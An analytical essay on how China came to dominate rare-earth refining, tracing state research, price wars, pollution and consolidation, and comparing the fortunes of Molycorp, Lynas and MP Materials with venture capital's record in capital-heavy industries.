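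In 1986 the Yuelong chemical plant in Shanghai skipped the usual pilot plants and went straight from computer calculations to full-scale production. Failure would have cost it tens of millions of yuan. China also made technical advances besides Xu's theory. *Trends and progress of the theory of countercurrent extraction* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) points out that Chinese researchers had worked on solvent extraction since the 1950s and had found a cheaper way to make very pure yttrium oxide.

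Neodymium magnets did not yet exist in 1972, so the order given that year should not be read as part of a plan for magnets. After Xu's group delivered, the military needed little neodymium, and the Baotou plant stopped separating it after using up its stockpile. The theory was already ten years old when the 863 Program, a national research programme that gave rare earths priority, began in 1986. The programme therefore cannot explain the theory, but it may have helped with later work on materials.

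### How the method spread

In 1976 about a hundred engineers and scientists from across the country took a month-long course on the theory at the Yuelong plant. Nobody patented the method. Xu told Zhu and colleagues that scientists of his generation thought it natural to hand their results to state factories, because the state had paid for the research and there were no private factories.

In the 1990s separation was very profitable, and local-government and private plants, especially in the coastal province of Jiangsu, hired the chief engineers of Yuelong and another large refinery. More than a hundred separation plants eventually opened. Between 1995 and 2005 they could process perhaps 150,000 tonnes a year, while world demand was about 100,000. They cut prices to win export orders until most of them earned very little. Xin reports margins as low as 1% to 5% and a fall of about 70% in the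 price of pure rare earths.

The state had already paid for the research and supplied the technology, so free copying did not discourage investment, and companies built too many plants. Price competition drove much of the growth, but it also made the industry unattractive to investors who needed high returns, including any venture fund that might have considered building a refinery outside China.

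### What foreign companies brought

Foreign companies moved equipment and expertise to China, mostly for their own reasons. Around 1990 the French authorities refused to extend Rhône-Poulenc's licence to dispose of radioactive waste at its La Rochelle plant, and the company began moving its separation work to China faster. Japanese companies closed refineries at about the same time and sent equipment and technology to China in return for supply contracts.

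Chinese visitors also learned from the American mine and refinery at Mountain Pass in California. Mark Smith, a former head of the company that ran it, says in Michigan Public's *How China came to rule the world of rare earth elements* that he showed Chinese groups around in the 1980s and 1990s and let them take photographs. The visits probably mattered less than this account suggests. Aqib and Nick of ChinaTalk argue that the equipment for mining and refining is ordinary and that China's advantage is knowing how to set it up and run it, which is hard to learn from photographs.

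Magnets are a clearer case of China buying expertise. General Motors and the Japanese company Sumitomo Special Metals each announced a powerful neodymium magnet in 1983, and General Motors set up a subsidiary in Indiana, Magnequench, to make them. In 1995 General Motors sold Magnequench to investors that included two Chinese companies. Bradsher reports in *Inside China's six-decade campaign to dominate rare earths* that both companies were led by sons-in-law of Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful politician. The American government allowed the sale because Americans would own the majority. Magnequench began moving its equipment to China in 2001 and closed its Indiana plant by 2004.

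The buyers' connections make it plausible that the Chinese government wanted the technology. But General Motors sold because it had decided to make fewer of its own parts, and the American majority owners, mainly institutional investors, accepted the move. The purchase shows that Chinese buyers took an opportunity, but it is weaker evidence of a long-term plan.

Magnequench later passed to the Canadian company now called Neo Performance Materials, which until 2025 also owned most of a refinery in Wuxi, near Shanghai. Under Neo, technicians there spent seven years learning to make extremely pure dysprosium, and the refinery is now the world's only source of the grade used in capacitors for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. A Chinese state-controlled company bought most of the refinery's shares on 1 April 2025. Three days later Beijing restricted exports of dysprosium.

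### Cheap power and unpaid damage

Chinese refiners had lower costs as well as a better method. According to *Rare Earths and Industry* (Bedford, 2025), they had cheap energy and credit, preferential taxes and lax environmental rules. Hart makes a similar case but acknowledges that China publishes no figures on its subsidies to rare-earth companies. He relies on a study of centrally owned state companies in all industries, which found that their subsidies exceeded their reported profits between 2001 and 2009. We can infer little from this about private refineries in Jiangsu, which would have had to borrow at higher rates than state companies did.

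The savings from weak environmental controls are better documented. In the southern clays, miners dug unlined pits, filled them with ore and poured in acid, which storms then washed out. In Baotou, refineries dumped radioactive waste where it threatened the Yellow River. China had no emission standards specific to the industry until 2011, after years of producing 97% of the world's supply.

According to official figures from 2012, restoring the land in Ganzhou, a city in the southern province of Jiangxi, would cost about $5.8 billion. The city's rare-earth industry had made an average profit of about $300 million a year between 2002 and 2012, or roughly $3.3 billion in all. If those figures are even approximately right, the industry would have lost money had it paid for the damage, even without counting harm to health. Local residents suffered most of the damage, while foreign buyers received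 part of the benefit as lower prices.

Standards were low partly by choice and partly because Beijing failed to control local governments, which earned revenue from the industry and repeatedly ignored orders to close dirty mines. In An'yuan, a county in Ganzhou, investigators found that about 20 officials had themselves taken part in illegal mining and bribery and had acquired 104 mining sites.

### A long campaign or a free-for-all

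Bradsher attributes China's position to decades of planning by its leaders. He begins in April 1964, when Deng visited the iron mine near Baotou that contains the world's largest rare-earth deposit and said that China needed to develop rare earths as well as steel. The five-year plan for 1981 to 1985 ordered higher output of rare-earth metals. Deng later compared China's rare earths to the Middle East's oil. Hart likewise credits coordinated action by the party, ministries, army and state companies, and Bedford writes that dominance "was by design".

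DiCarlo, Combs and Deberdt (2025), in *Fractured Extraction*, describe a much less orderly process. In their account, the central government gave provinces and prefectures the power to license mines during the reforms of the 1980s. Local officials who wanted growth and tax revenue rushed to supply foreign buyers, and by the early 1990s hundreds of companies held exploration and mining licences. The central government then spent decades trying to regain control, and local officials complied when it suited them. DiCarlo and colleagues build on work by the geographer Julie Klinger, who showed how exaggerated fears of scarcity helped justify militarised mining. Klinger gives the state a large role, but she treats security policy more as something politicians and officials improvised from fears and ambitions than as a calculated plan for world markets.

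The campaign account explains the early research well. Private investors would hardly have paid for Xu's work in 1972, when the military was the only urgent customer and China had almost no private industry. The account also explains why China kept training specialists and funding institutes when prices were low. But it doesn't explain the 1990s well. The fastest growth on record, 22% a year, came when the central government was suspending licences and trying to keep private firms out of the southern clays. Officials who wanted to dominate the world market would not normally try to stop the producers who were increasing China's share of it.

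Chinese producers, scientists and officials all seem to have tried to end the price war. This is another difficulty for the view that the government aimed to drive foreign competitors out, since a government with that aim might have welcomed a price war. Producers tried to fix prices in 1994, and Xu and other scientists wrote to Premier Wen Jiabao in 2005 and 2006 to complain about the waste of a national resource. In 2006 the government restricted exports and announced that it would limit production. Even Bradsher describes the industry before Wen's reforms as fragmented and made up mostly of private companies.

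Illegal output also suggests that the state was not running a coordinated campaign. Europe, Japan and the United States recorded imports of about 71,000 tonnes of Chinese rare-earth products in 2008, when the export quota was 57,000. Michigan Public cites estimates that up to 30% of production in the mid-2000s was illegal, and Bradsher says that criminal groups controlled about half of it by 2010. Hart plausibly replies that the government tolerated some illegal mining because its quotas were too low to supply Chinese magnet makers. That may be true, but tolerating illegal mining falls well short of coordinating a campaign.

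The evidence of planning is clearer further along the supply chain. The export quotas covered ores, oxides and metals but not magnets, and in 2000 the government cut the quota for crude chlorides while raising it for purer products. The quotas and later taxes made rare earths cheaper inside China than outside, so manufacturers could save money by moving there. From 1990 the government welcomed foreign investment in manufacturing that used rare earths, while restricting it in mining and separation. China's consumption of rare earths rose from about 19,000 tonnes in 2000 to 77,000 in 2010. Cheaper labour and the general growth of Chinese manufacturing would have raised it anyway, but the details of the quotas show that officials wanted China to export more processed products, and the industry moved in that direction.

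The state also shaped local competition, as several local governments each backed their own companies against the others. This predictably led to national overcapacity. Ganzhou received 458 million yuan from the finance ministry in 2015 and could give its companies subsidies worth 5–7% of sales. Baotou offers its refiners and magnet makers cheap electricity and loans. Sichuan, according to DiCarlo and colleagues, supports small mines that produce cerium even though the country already has too much of it. Much of this evidence is recent, but the motives were the same in the 1990s.

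The central government appears to have planned a rare-earth industry and paid for the knowledge it needed. It does not appear to have planned the price war that eliminated most foreign competitors, though its tax refunds and weak enforcement helped make that possible. From about 1999 it deliberately used China's resulting position to attract manufacturers, but it gained firm control of the refineries only much later. This sequence suggests that state research and tolerance of losses and pollution mattered greatly, but so did private owners who were free to copy, expand and undercut state plants. China's share of mining peaked before the central government merged the industry, so the mergers cannot explain how China became dominant.

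### Six groups, then two

An attempt to form national rare-earth groups failed in 2002 because provinces did not want to hand a profitable local industry to a company based elsewhere. In 2011 the central government began a harsher campaign against illegal mining. Inspectors raided mines without warning, seized illegal ore and sometimes blew up the sites. Local interests still influenced where enforcement happened. In Baotou, DiCarlo and colleagues note, officials moved seriously against illegal mining only after it had reduced the profits of the local state steel company.

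By 2016 the government had pushed the surviving licensed companies into six state-controlled groups, which soon held nearly all the mining and separation quotas. Aqib and Nick write that Beijing had originally wanted two groups, one in the north and one in the south, but southern governments resisted. Consolidation was simpler in the north because most of the ore there came from a single mine that a state steelmaker already ran. The southern clays are scattered over hillsides in several provinces, each with its own companies and jobs to protect.

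Michigan Public says the six groups allowed China to control both supply and price. But in March 2021 Xiao Yaqing, then the industry minister, complained that "vicious competition" was making companies sell rare earths at the price of earth, which suggests that control over price was still limited. Many private firms also still operated beneath the state groups.

In December 2021 the government merged three of the six rare-earth companies to create China Rare Earth Group, and a fourth, from Guangdong, joined in 2024. The group is based in Ganzhou and controls most of the country's heavy rare earths. The central agency that supervises state companies owns 31% of it directly. The city of Ganzhou fought to keep a stake because it needed the income.

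China Northern Rare Earth, based in Baotou, is the larger of the two producers and specialises in light rare earths. Hart lists it as centrally owned, but Aqib and Nick describe it as locally owned, and DiCarlo and colleagues say that Baotou's government owns it. The latter two accounts seem more reliable because they examine ownership and local politics closely. The central government therefore still directs this half of the duopoly mostly through quotas and party discipline.

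China Northern, a listed company, earned a net profit of 2.25 billion yuan on sales of 42.56 billion in 2025, a margin of about 5% in a year of rising prices. The southern group publishes no accounts for the whole company, but its listed subsidiary lost about 287 million yuan in 2024. These are modest results for companies with so much of the world market, and their state owners have kept them operating through such years.

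The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology sets the two groups' yearly quotas for mining and for smelting and separation. In 2025 it stopped publishing the totals, so outsiders can no longer compare permitted output with demand. The government has also become much more protective of its experts. In 1980 Xu explained his early method to foreign specialists at a conference in Belgium and answered questions from Rhône-Poulenc employees. In 2025, according to press reports cited by Aqib and Nick, the commerce ministry asked rare-earth companies for lists of their technical staff, and some employees had to hand over their passports.

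### Ore from Myanmar

The quotas do not allow for enough heavy rare earths to supply China's magnet makers. Aqib and Nick estimate that the 260,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets China made in 2024 required about 1,750 tonnes of dysprosium. That year's quotas allowed for less than 900 tonnes. Aqib and Nick attribute the difference to hidden overproduction in southern China and ore smuggled from Myanmar.

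Their estimate assumes that every magnet must withstand heat and therefore contains dysprosium. If only half of them did, at the same average rate, demand would be about 875 tonnes and the gap would nearly disappear. The true shortfall is therefore uncertain, but the dependence on Myanmar is clear. When China closed its dirtier mines, many small operators moved across the border to Myanmar, where Chinese companies now mine similar clays and do similar damage to the land and water.

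Bedford puts China and Myanmar's combined share of heavy rare-earth mining at about 98% and says that China processes all of Myanmar's output. He concludes that new refineries elsewhere will achieve little for heavy rare earths unless they have a source of ore. The shortage of ore also limits China's control. Its government can assign quotas to two companies at home, but some of the most important ore comes from Myanmar, which is in a civil war, through a trade that Beijing has not managed to regulate.

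## What happened to privately financed rare-earth producers outside China

Mountain Pass, a privately owned mine and refinery in the California desert, was once the world's largest supplier of rare earths, according to *Investors believe end nigh for cult stock Molycorp*. The Molybdenum Corporation of America began mining there in 1952, and the oil company Unocal bought the business in 1977. In the mid-1990s the site produced about 19,000 tonnes of rare-earth oxide a year, according to the 2010 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of Molycorp, a later owner. That was more than half of what all mines outside China produced in 1991.

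Conditions favoured Mountain Pass in those years. Its ore, at 8–9% rare-earth oxide, was among the richest in the world, and China still produced only a fifth of the world's rare earths in 1985. Waste disposal was cheap because a pipeline carried the refinery's salty wastewater to evaporation ponds on a dry lake bed.

Unocal stopped all chemical processing in 1998, mainly because the pipeline had leaked, and the regional water board ordered a clean-up the same year. Unocal stopped mining and milling in November 2002. Prices had weakened, the site was running out of room for mill waste, and permits for a new waste facility were late. Unocal then got rid of nearly all the mining equipment.

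Pollution control therefore ended American rare-earth separation before low prices closed the mine. The two causes are hard to disentangle completely, because China already dominated world output by 1998 and a new pipeline would have been a better investment in a stronger market. An oil company could presumably have afforded the repairs, but it may not have thought such a small market worth the expense.

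### Molycorp's plan

Chevron acquired Unocal in 2005 and sold Mountain Pass in 2008 to a group of investors, whose company became Molycorp. Molycorp listed on the New York Stock Exchange in July 2010, the same month China sharply cut its export quota. Between October 2009 and December 2010, rare-earth prices rose by an average of about 780%.

By early 2011, two share sales had left Molycorp with about $534 million for its plans. Rebuilding its site to produce 19,050 tonnes a year by the end of 2012, and expanding into metals and magnets, would cost $531 million. The board then approved a second phase, for another $250 million, to reach 40,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2013, about a third of estimated world demand in 2010.

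Molycorp disclosed that no outsider had reviewed the cost estimate for the second phase and that nobody had studied its operating costs in detail. The company had not raised the money for it or secured buyers for the extra output. Customers had expressed interest in buying 158% of the first phase's planned output for 2013, but mostly in non-binding letters.

The design was also ambitious. To avoid relying on evaporation ponds again, Molycorp planned a plant that would turn salty wastewater back into the hydrochloric acid and caustic soda used in separation. It also reported recovering more than 98% of several rare earths at "commercial scale", which it defined as a rate within a factor of ten of its target.

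In April 2011 Molycorp bought a controlling stake in a refinery in Estonia and all of an American alloy maker. In June 2012 it bought Neo Material Technologies, the Canadian owner of Magnequench, for $1.3 billion, according to *Molycorp shuts down Mountain Pass rare earth plant*. That was far more than the budget for both phases at Mountain Pass. The average price of neodymium oxide in 2012 was about half its 2011 level. Molycorp meant Mountain Pass to supply the factories it had bought, but Mountain Pass could not produce enough, so the factories kept buying from other companies.

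AIST's *Molycorp Reports Record Fiscal Year 2011 Results* (2012) shows that Molycorp accepted higher costs to finish rebuilding Mountain Pass sooner. Even so, the site produced only 3,473 tonnes in 2013 and 4,785 in 2014, or 18% and 25% of the first phase's capacity, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Rare Earth Production Rises in Q4 at Molycorp's Mountain Pass Facility*. In its *Form 10-K* for 2013, Molycorp blamed defective engineering work, late equipment and bottlenecks in the mill and the chemical plant. It still aimed to reach a yearly rate of 23,000 tonnes by the last quarter of 2014, but the actual rate in that quarter was about 5,300.

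### Falling prices or a faulty plant

When Molycorp closed Mountain Pass in 2015, it called low prices a key factor. To get a rough idea of the effect of prices apart from that of the plant, suppose that 15% of the output is neodymium and praseodymium, in a ratio of three to one, and the rest is equal parts lanthanum and cerium. This is close to what this type of ore yields. At the prices in Molycorp's 2013 filing, a kilogram of this mixture, once separated, was worth about $9 in 2008, $118 in 2011, $35 in 2012 and $18 at the end of 2013.

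Prices had collapsed from their peak but were still twice as high as when the investors bought the mine. Lanthanum and cerium accounted for over 70% of the mixture's value in 2011, and the price of each then fell from about $100 a kilogram to $6. *'Sick industry' struggles to take on China* (Quiñones, 2015) describes one-ton bags of lanthanum, each worth about $100,000 at 2011 prices, littering the warehouse floor at Mountain Pass.

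The 4,785 tonnes that Mountain Pass produced in 2014 would have sold for about $86 million at $18 a kilogram, or about $168 million at the 2012 average price. If the plant had worked as designed, its output would have sold for about $340 million even at the lower price, though Molycorp might have struggled to sell so much lanthanum and cerium. On these assumptions, the faulty plant cost Molycorp about three times as much revenue as the fall in prices after 2012. The loss from falling prices looks much larger when measured from 2011, but a company planning a mine to last decades should not have counted on that year's prices.

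Molycorp's group accounts also suggest that prices were not the only problem. According to Engineering News' *Molycorp stock falls on reporting Q4, FY loss*, the company sold 13,019 tonnes in 2014 at an average of $36.53 a kilogram and made a gross loss of $99.6 million, before head-office costs and interest. At the previous year's average of $43.07, those sales would have brought in $85 million more, still less than the loss.

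Molycorp had warned in its 2010 filing that competitors might cut prices to hurt it once it reached full production. But prices fell while its Mountain Pass mine was producing very little, so the mine's output can hardly have prompted the fall.

Molycorp filed for bankruptcy on 25 June 2015 with $1.7 billion of debt (Miller and Zheng, 2015, *Molycorp Files for Bankruptcy Protection*). Its shares had fallen from a peak of $74.22 in May 2011 to 49 cents by March 2015. High Country News suspects that directors and bondholders saw the trouble early but had too much at stake to stop rebuilding the plant. That may explain why the rebuilding continued, but Molycorp was under no such pressure to buy Neo.

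An attempt to auction Molycorp failed. According to a report carried by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the company had spent $1.7 billion on its Mountain Pass business, more than twice the budget for both phases, and the only bid for that business came from bondholders. Molycorp planned to leave bankruptcy with Neo as its main business and the investment firm Oaktree as its main owner.

### Lynas and its patient lenders

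The Australian company Lynas started production at about the same time, with a mine in Western Australia and a refinery in Malaysia. Japan invested $250 million in the company in 2011, after China temporarily cut off Japan's supplies, according to Fortune's *China controls 70% of the world's critical rare earth minerals* (2024). JOGMEC, a Japanese government agency that secures raw materials, and the trading house Sojitz provided most of the money through a $225 million loan. In return, they wanted a supply of rare earths for Japanese manufacturers.

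Lynas also began badly. It lost A$345.4 million before tax in the year to June 2014, including a write-down of A$196.4 million on its mine and refinery, and another A$118.6 million the following year, according to Engineering News' *Lynas narrows FY losses*. Its lenders, who had already postponed some of the loan's conditions, now cut that year's repayment from $205 million to $2 million and moved the final deadline back two years to June 2018, Mining Monthly reported. Lynas's sales in the year to June 2015 were A$144.6 million, so it could not have made the original payment from revenue.

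In September 2016 Lynas warned again that it needed easier terms or new funding. Its lenders continued to support it, and Quinn's *Lynas improvements maintained* reports that they also cut the interest rate when Lynas reached a target for NdPr output. The target was set in tonnes, which made sense because the lenders wanted the metal at least as much as the interest.

Lynas made its first annual profit as a rare-earth producer, A$53.1 million, in the year to June 2018, according to Lynas Corporation's *2018 Annual Report* (2018). It produced 5,444 tonnes of NdPr that year, slightly more than the hypothetical plant discussed earlier.

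Private investors, as well as Japan, were patient with Lynas. In mid-2017 the company owed $425 million, of which $225 million was in convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares. The main bondholder, the American investment firm Mt Kellett, had agreed to wait longer for repayment. Over the following year, holders exchanged almost $210 million of the bonds for shares and benefited from a rising share price, while Lynas repaid $50 million to its Japanese lenders.

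In 2019 the Japanese lenders extended the loan to 2030 and cut the interest rate from 3.75% to 2.5%, according to Mining Weekly's *Lynas extends JARE debt*. Lynas promised Japanese customers priority on up to 7,200 tonnes a year until 2038. A commercial lender charging 10% on the remaining $147 million would have cost Lynas about $11 million more a year. The low interest rate was a fairly small benefit compared with the lenders' earlier decision not to demand $205 million. In 2023 the same backers provided another A$200 million and waived $11.5 million of interest owed since 2016, according to Kitco News' *Rare earths producer Lynas secures A$200M from Japanese govt* (2023).

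Japan largely achieved its goal of relying less on Chinese rare earths. A former Japanese minister told Fortune that the country had cut its dependence from 80–90% to about 60%. Amanda Lacaze, Lynas's chief executive, said Japanese money and patience kept the company in business through years of very low prices.

Saving Molycorp would have required much more from lenders than saving Lynas did. In 2016 Lynas was roughly breaking even in cash, so its lenders mainly had to wait. Molycorp was losing money even before it paid interest, and it owed four times as much as Lynas did in 2017. Its lenders would have had to keep adding money until engineers fixed the plant.

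### Mountain Pass under MP Materials

Mountain Pass reopened in 2017 under a new company, MP Materials. Peter Harrell, a former American official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *MP Materials, Intel, and Sovereign Wealth Funds*, says MP received some federal grants before its much larger agreement with the Defense Department in July 2025. He also says the company had been sending its ore to China, where factories turned it into magnets.

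Selling concentrate was a sensible way to restart, because it let MP earn money from the mine without first mastering the chemical plant, which Molycorp had failed to do. But it also meant a private American company was supplying China's refineries. As McGee would have predicted, a new owner reopened the closed mine within two years, but separation took longer to resume. MP was separating NdPr itself by the time of its 2024 annual report, which Bedford quotes.

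Prices had fallen again by then. James Litinsky, MP's chief executive, said in 2024 that market conditions had "destroyed most of the hoped-for projects" of a few years earlier. Fortune reported that two Australian companies were in difficulty despite government loans. Iluka had borrowed A$1.25 billion for a refinery whose estimated cost had risen to as much as A$1.8 billion. Arafura had a loan of A$840 million, its permits and most of its buyers, but it could not start building because it lacked equity investment. Even with a government loan, shareholders take the first losses if prices stay low.

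### Comparing the accounts

Chinese producers suffer from the same price swings. Bedford compared the annual return on assets (profit as a percentage of everything a company owns) of Lynas, MP and the listed subsidiaries of China's two state groups between 2010 and 2024. He found that returns fluctuated far more than is usual in mining and attributes much of this to Chinese decisions on quotas, exports and pollution.

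Lynas's accounts show wide swings in profit. Lynas Rare Earths' *2022 Annual Report* (2022) shows a loss of A$19.4 million in the year to June 2020 and, two years later, a profit of A$540.8 million on sales of A$920 million. Profit fell to A$84.5 million in the year to June 2024 and to A$8.0 million the following year. Lynas Rare Earths' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows a recovery to A$222.4 million.

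Even so, Lynas stayed profitable in the year to June 2024, while China Rare Earth Group's listed subsidiary lost money in calendar 2024. These results do not support the idea that Chinese state companies survive because they earn more, though the subsidiary holds only a small part of the group's business. Bedford's comparison also leaves out Molycorp, which makes private ownership outside China look safer than it was.

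| Company | Main capital | Source | State support | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molycorp, 2008–2015 | $534m from share sales by early 2011, $1.7bn of debt by 2015 | Stock market and bondholders | Applied for a federal loan guarantee | Bankrupt after reaching a quarter of planned output |
| Lynas, 2011–2024 | $225m loan, $225m of convertible bonds, shares | Japanese agency and trading house, private investors | Long, cheap loan with postponed repayments | First profit in 2018, largest producer outside China |
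| MP Materials, 2017 to mid-2025 | Shares and debt | Private investors, then the stock market | Federal grants | Sold concentrate to China, later separated NdPr |

Three companies are a small sample, and two of them ran the same mine. Lynas had different ore from Molycorp and much less debt. It appointed Lacaze as chief executive in June 2014 and cut administrative costs by A$84 million the following year. Her management and the lenders' patience both helped, but the accounts cannot show which mattered more.

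Venture capital also did not provide most of the money for any of the three producers, so their record is little direct evidence of how a venture-backed refiner would have done. Molycorp's history does suggest that a fund can make money in this industry despite its deadline. Early shareholders were already selling stock by March 2011, when the share price had reached as high as $62.80. A fund that bought in 2008 and sold then could have made an excellent return, even though the refinery never reached its planned output.

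## The record of venture capital in capital-heavy industries

Venture funds have rarely paid for rare-earth refineries, so the best evidence of how such investments would perform comes from similar industries. The largest example is clean technology, where start-ups also tried to build factories and sell into commodity markets. Venture funds put over $25 billion into clean-technology companies between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016).

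They took their deals from Crunchbase, a database of funding rounds. For each company, they estimated how much investors in the A-round, usually the first large sale of shares to venture funds, had got back by the end of 2014.

| Type of company | Example | Returned per dollar invested |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | Solyndra, solar tubes | 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | Better Place, electric-car charging | 5 cents |
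| Software and software-based devices | Nest, thermostats | About $3.50 |
| Finance for projects with proven technology | Solar farms | 25 cents |
| Other, including recycling and consulting | Waste processing | 20 cents |

A start-up with a new way to separate rare earths would belong in the first row, and one that recycles old magnets might belong in the last.

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why companies with new science did badly, all of which apply to rare-earth refining. The companies tied up money for longer than the three to five years that funds prefer. They often raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. They sold commodities at thin margins, which left little to spend on research. And the utilities and industrial groups that might have bought them did not want risky young companies.

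Medical start-ups also need a lot of money and time, but drug companies often buy them before their products reach the market. Gaddy and colleagues consider this the main difference from clean technology, although the gap they found is small. About 6% of medical start-ups sold themselves on good terms, compared with just under 4% of clean technology start-ups.

The estimates depend on some bold assumptions. About 90% of the companies had not closed, been sold or gone public. Gaddy and colleagues counted these companies as worthless if they had raised no money for three years, and left out the rest. They also assumed that A-round investors still owned 12% of every company at the end. This probably overstates the returns from companies that build factories, because they need more funding rounds, each of which shrinks the earlier investors' stake.

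Adding a single company could also change the results a great deal. The sample starts in 2006, so it leaves out Tesla, whose A-round investors paid $7.5 million in 2004 for shares worth about $192 million when the company listed in 2010. Investors in the hardware group lost about $500 million and got back 5 cents on the dollar, so they must have put in about $525 million. Including Tesla would raise the group's return to about 41 cents on the dollar. If Tesla's investors had kept their shares until the end of 2013, the group as a whole would have made a profit. A fair comparison would also have to include the failures of 2004, but venture returns depend so heavily on rare winners that six years of deals are too few to establish the long-run average.

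Gaddy and colleagues argue that most of the companies would have failed even without the financial crisis, cheap natural gas or the glut of Chinese solar panels. That is hard to establish from a single boom, and a state programme helped create the glut. The solar losses may therefore reflect competition from subsidised Chinese factories as much as the limits of venture capital, and a rare-earth start-up would face both problems.

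### What venture funds choose

The economists Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda argued in 2020 that only a very narrow band of innovations meets venture investors' requirements. Funds do best with ideas they can test quickly and cheaply, because they can stop paying when a test fails. A software company can put a product in front of customers within months, whereas Molycorp had to build its refinery to find out whether it worked. Lerner and Nanda also worried that a small number of investors control much of the money, so that a few people's preferences determine which technologies get funded.

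Brown and Singh (2024) report in *Why Venture Capital Is Indispensable for U.S. Industrial Strategy* that as much as 90% of venture investment goes into software. They still consider venture capital the main means of bringing new technology to market. They argue that venture investors accept more risk and wait longer than other investors, and that the American government is unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of dollars commercialising hardware itself. They want the government to make hardware more attractive to funds, above all by signing contracts. They note that American chip companies took the lead in the 1960s because military and NASA orders followed the research money.

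Brown is a partner at the venture firm Shield Capital, so he has an interest in policies that raise the returns on such investments. His argument also supports much of the claim about state programmes. If venture funds will finance strategic hardware only after the government has supplied research, customers and some of the capital, they are useful partners to the state but cannot replace it.

Khan (2025), in *The Missing Middle*, a later report from the same institute, places the problem at the first commercial plant, which typically costs $50 million to $300 million. A company can raise about $20 million to show that its technology works, and infrastructure investors will finance plants of a proven type. But a first commercial plant costs too much for most venture funds and is too uncertain for lenders, who want an operating record and signed sales contracts.

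Khan sampled 1,098 companies in five hardware fields, including batteries and semiconductors but not mining or refining. Between 2020 and 2024, they completed 294 Series A rounds, averaging $28.8 million, and 205 Series B rounds, averaging $51.9 million. They also completed 184 later rounds, averaging $370 million, about seven times the Series B average.

These figures are weak evidence of a gap. A 30% drop from one round to the next is modest for venture capital, and in the clean-technology study only a third of companies with an A-round later disclosed a B-round. Khan gives no comparable figures for software. The total invested also rose at every stage and reached $68 billion in the later rounds, though a few very large deals may account for much of that.

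Khan's interviews with ten venture firms are more persuasive. One investor explained that most funds cannot take the risk of backing a company that has no revenue and needs $50 million for its first plant. Investors who want public money to share their risks have a reason to say this, but lenders' requirements support the claim. However, the two reports are not independent, since Khan credits Singh with guiding the work from start to finish.

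High cost alone does not keep private investors away, as an exception in Khan's report shows. Private investment in data centres rose from $11 billion in 2020 to $50 billion in 2024, even though they cost far more than most first plants. Large technology companies had signed long contracts to use them, and lenders already understood the power and cooling equipment. Rare-earth separation also uses old and familiar methods, but a new refiner has no operating record and few customers willing to sign long contracts.

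### SpaceX and Tesla

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002, comes closest to refuting the claim. It needed factories and test sites before it could earn much, and it now launches most of the world's satellites. Launching is a service, so it falls outside a strict definition of a strategic input, but losing access to it would harm an army as much as losing such an input.

Elon Musk put about $100 million of his own money into SpaceX. In 2006, before any of the company's rockets had reached orbit, NASA agreed to pay it $278 million to develop a way of delivering cargo to the International Space Station. NASA paid in instalments as SpaceX met technical milestones. The venture firm Founders Fund invested $20 million in 2008, the year of SpaceX's third failed launch. The fourth launch succeeded that September, and in December NASA ordered twelve cargo flights for $1.6 billion.

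By 2012 SpaceX had received about $1 billion. Only about a fifth came from selling shares, roughly half of them to Musk. Most of the rest came from customers, the largest of which was NASA.

Tesla relied on private money for longer. Musk supplied $6.5 million of its $7.5 million A-round, and a second round raised $13 million in 2005. In 2008 it began delivering an electric sports car based on a design by the British carmaker Lotus. Using that design spared Tesla the cost of a large factory. The Energy Department lent it $465 million in 2010 to develop its next car and equip a plant. Tesla went public a few months later at a value of $1.6 billion and repaid the loan in 2013, nine years early.

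In both companies, a rich individual with no fund deadline took much of the earliest risk, and public money arrived in time to pay for the expensive stage. Their success shows that a private firm can win a strong position in a capital-heavy industry, but it is much weaker evidence that venture funds can do so unaided.

Public money alone was not enough either. Solyndra received about $500 million in federal loan guarantees, slightly more than Tesla borrowed, and went bankrupt in 2011. It sold solar panels, which buyers compare mainly on price, and cheap silicon panels from China undercut it. Tesla's first customers paid for a fast electric car that nobody else sold. NdPr oxide is much more like a solar panel, because all a magnet maker gains from a new refiner's oxide is a safer supply.

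SpaceX had a different advantage because its main American rivals charged the government high prices and American rules largely kept cheap Chinese rockets out of the market. A newcomer could therefore win by charging less. A newcomer in rare earths faces established Chinese companies that already charge low prices.

Both companies could also hope to grow for decades. The world car market is hundreds of times larger than the rare-earth market, and SpaceX created new demand for its rockets by selling internet access from its own satellites. That prospect let SpaceX stay private for more than twenty years while early investors sold their shares to later ones. A refiner with thin profits in a small market would struggle to attract such later investors.

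Government orders could do less for magnet makers than NASA's orders did for rocket companies. Jack Lifton, a rare-earths specialist interviewed by The Wire China, estimates that the United States needs about 17,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year, of which defence accounts for 2,000. Military orders could keep a small factory busy, but a large one would have to sell mostly to carmakers and other commercial buyers.

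### Companies that nobody started

Databases of funding rounds contain only companies that raised money. They omit companies that looked for investors and found none. They also omit people who never started a company, such as a chemist who thought of a cheaper separation process in 2012 but took a job elsewhere after seeing what had happened to the solar start-ups.

Very few rare-earth start-ups seem to have existed until recently. John Maslin, who founded the magnet maker Vulcan Elements in 2023, told The Wire China that he could count the companies making a serious attempt outside China on less than one hand. The failure of so few companies would prove little. If five start-ups had tried, each with a 10% chance of a big success, roughly the rate that venture funds hope for, there would still have been a 59% chance that all five failed. Each one's chance of dominating the industry would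 have been far lower than 10%.

The missing companies have two possible explanations. Founders and investors may have judged correctly that they would lose, which would support the claim. Or investors may have followed fashion and left good projects unfunded. Data on returns cannot distinguish between the two, because companies that were never founded have no returns to measure.

### Rare-earth start-ups since 2025

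More companies are now trying, and Vulcan has raised the most money among those with detailed public figures. In 2025 it opened a factory in Durham, North Carolina, that can make 10 tonnes of magnets a year from oxides it buys. Maslin estimated that all the equipment cost less than $10 million. In August 2025 venture funds led by Altimeter Capital invested $65 million at a valuation of more than $200 million. An industry executive told The Wire China that a factory of that size might sell about $2 million of magnets a year, so the investors were paying for Vulcan's potential growth.

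Three months later Vulcan announced $1.22 billion of further funding for a factory that would make 10,000 tonnes a year, five times the size of the plant it had planned before the deal. The Pentagon would lend $620 million, the Commerce Department would buy a $50 million stake and private investors would provide $550 million. Federal money accounts for 55% of the new funding and probably helped to attract the rest. State and local authorities have offered up to $120 million more in incentives.

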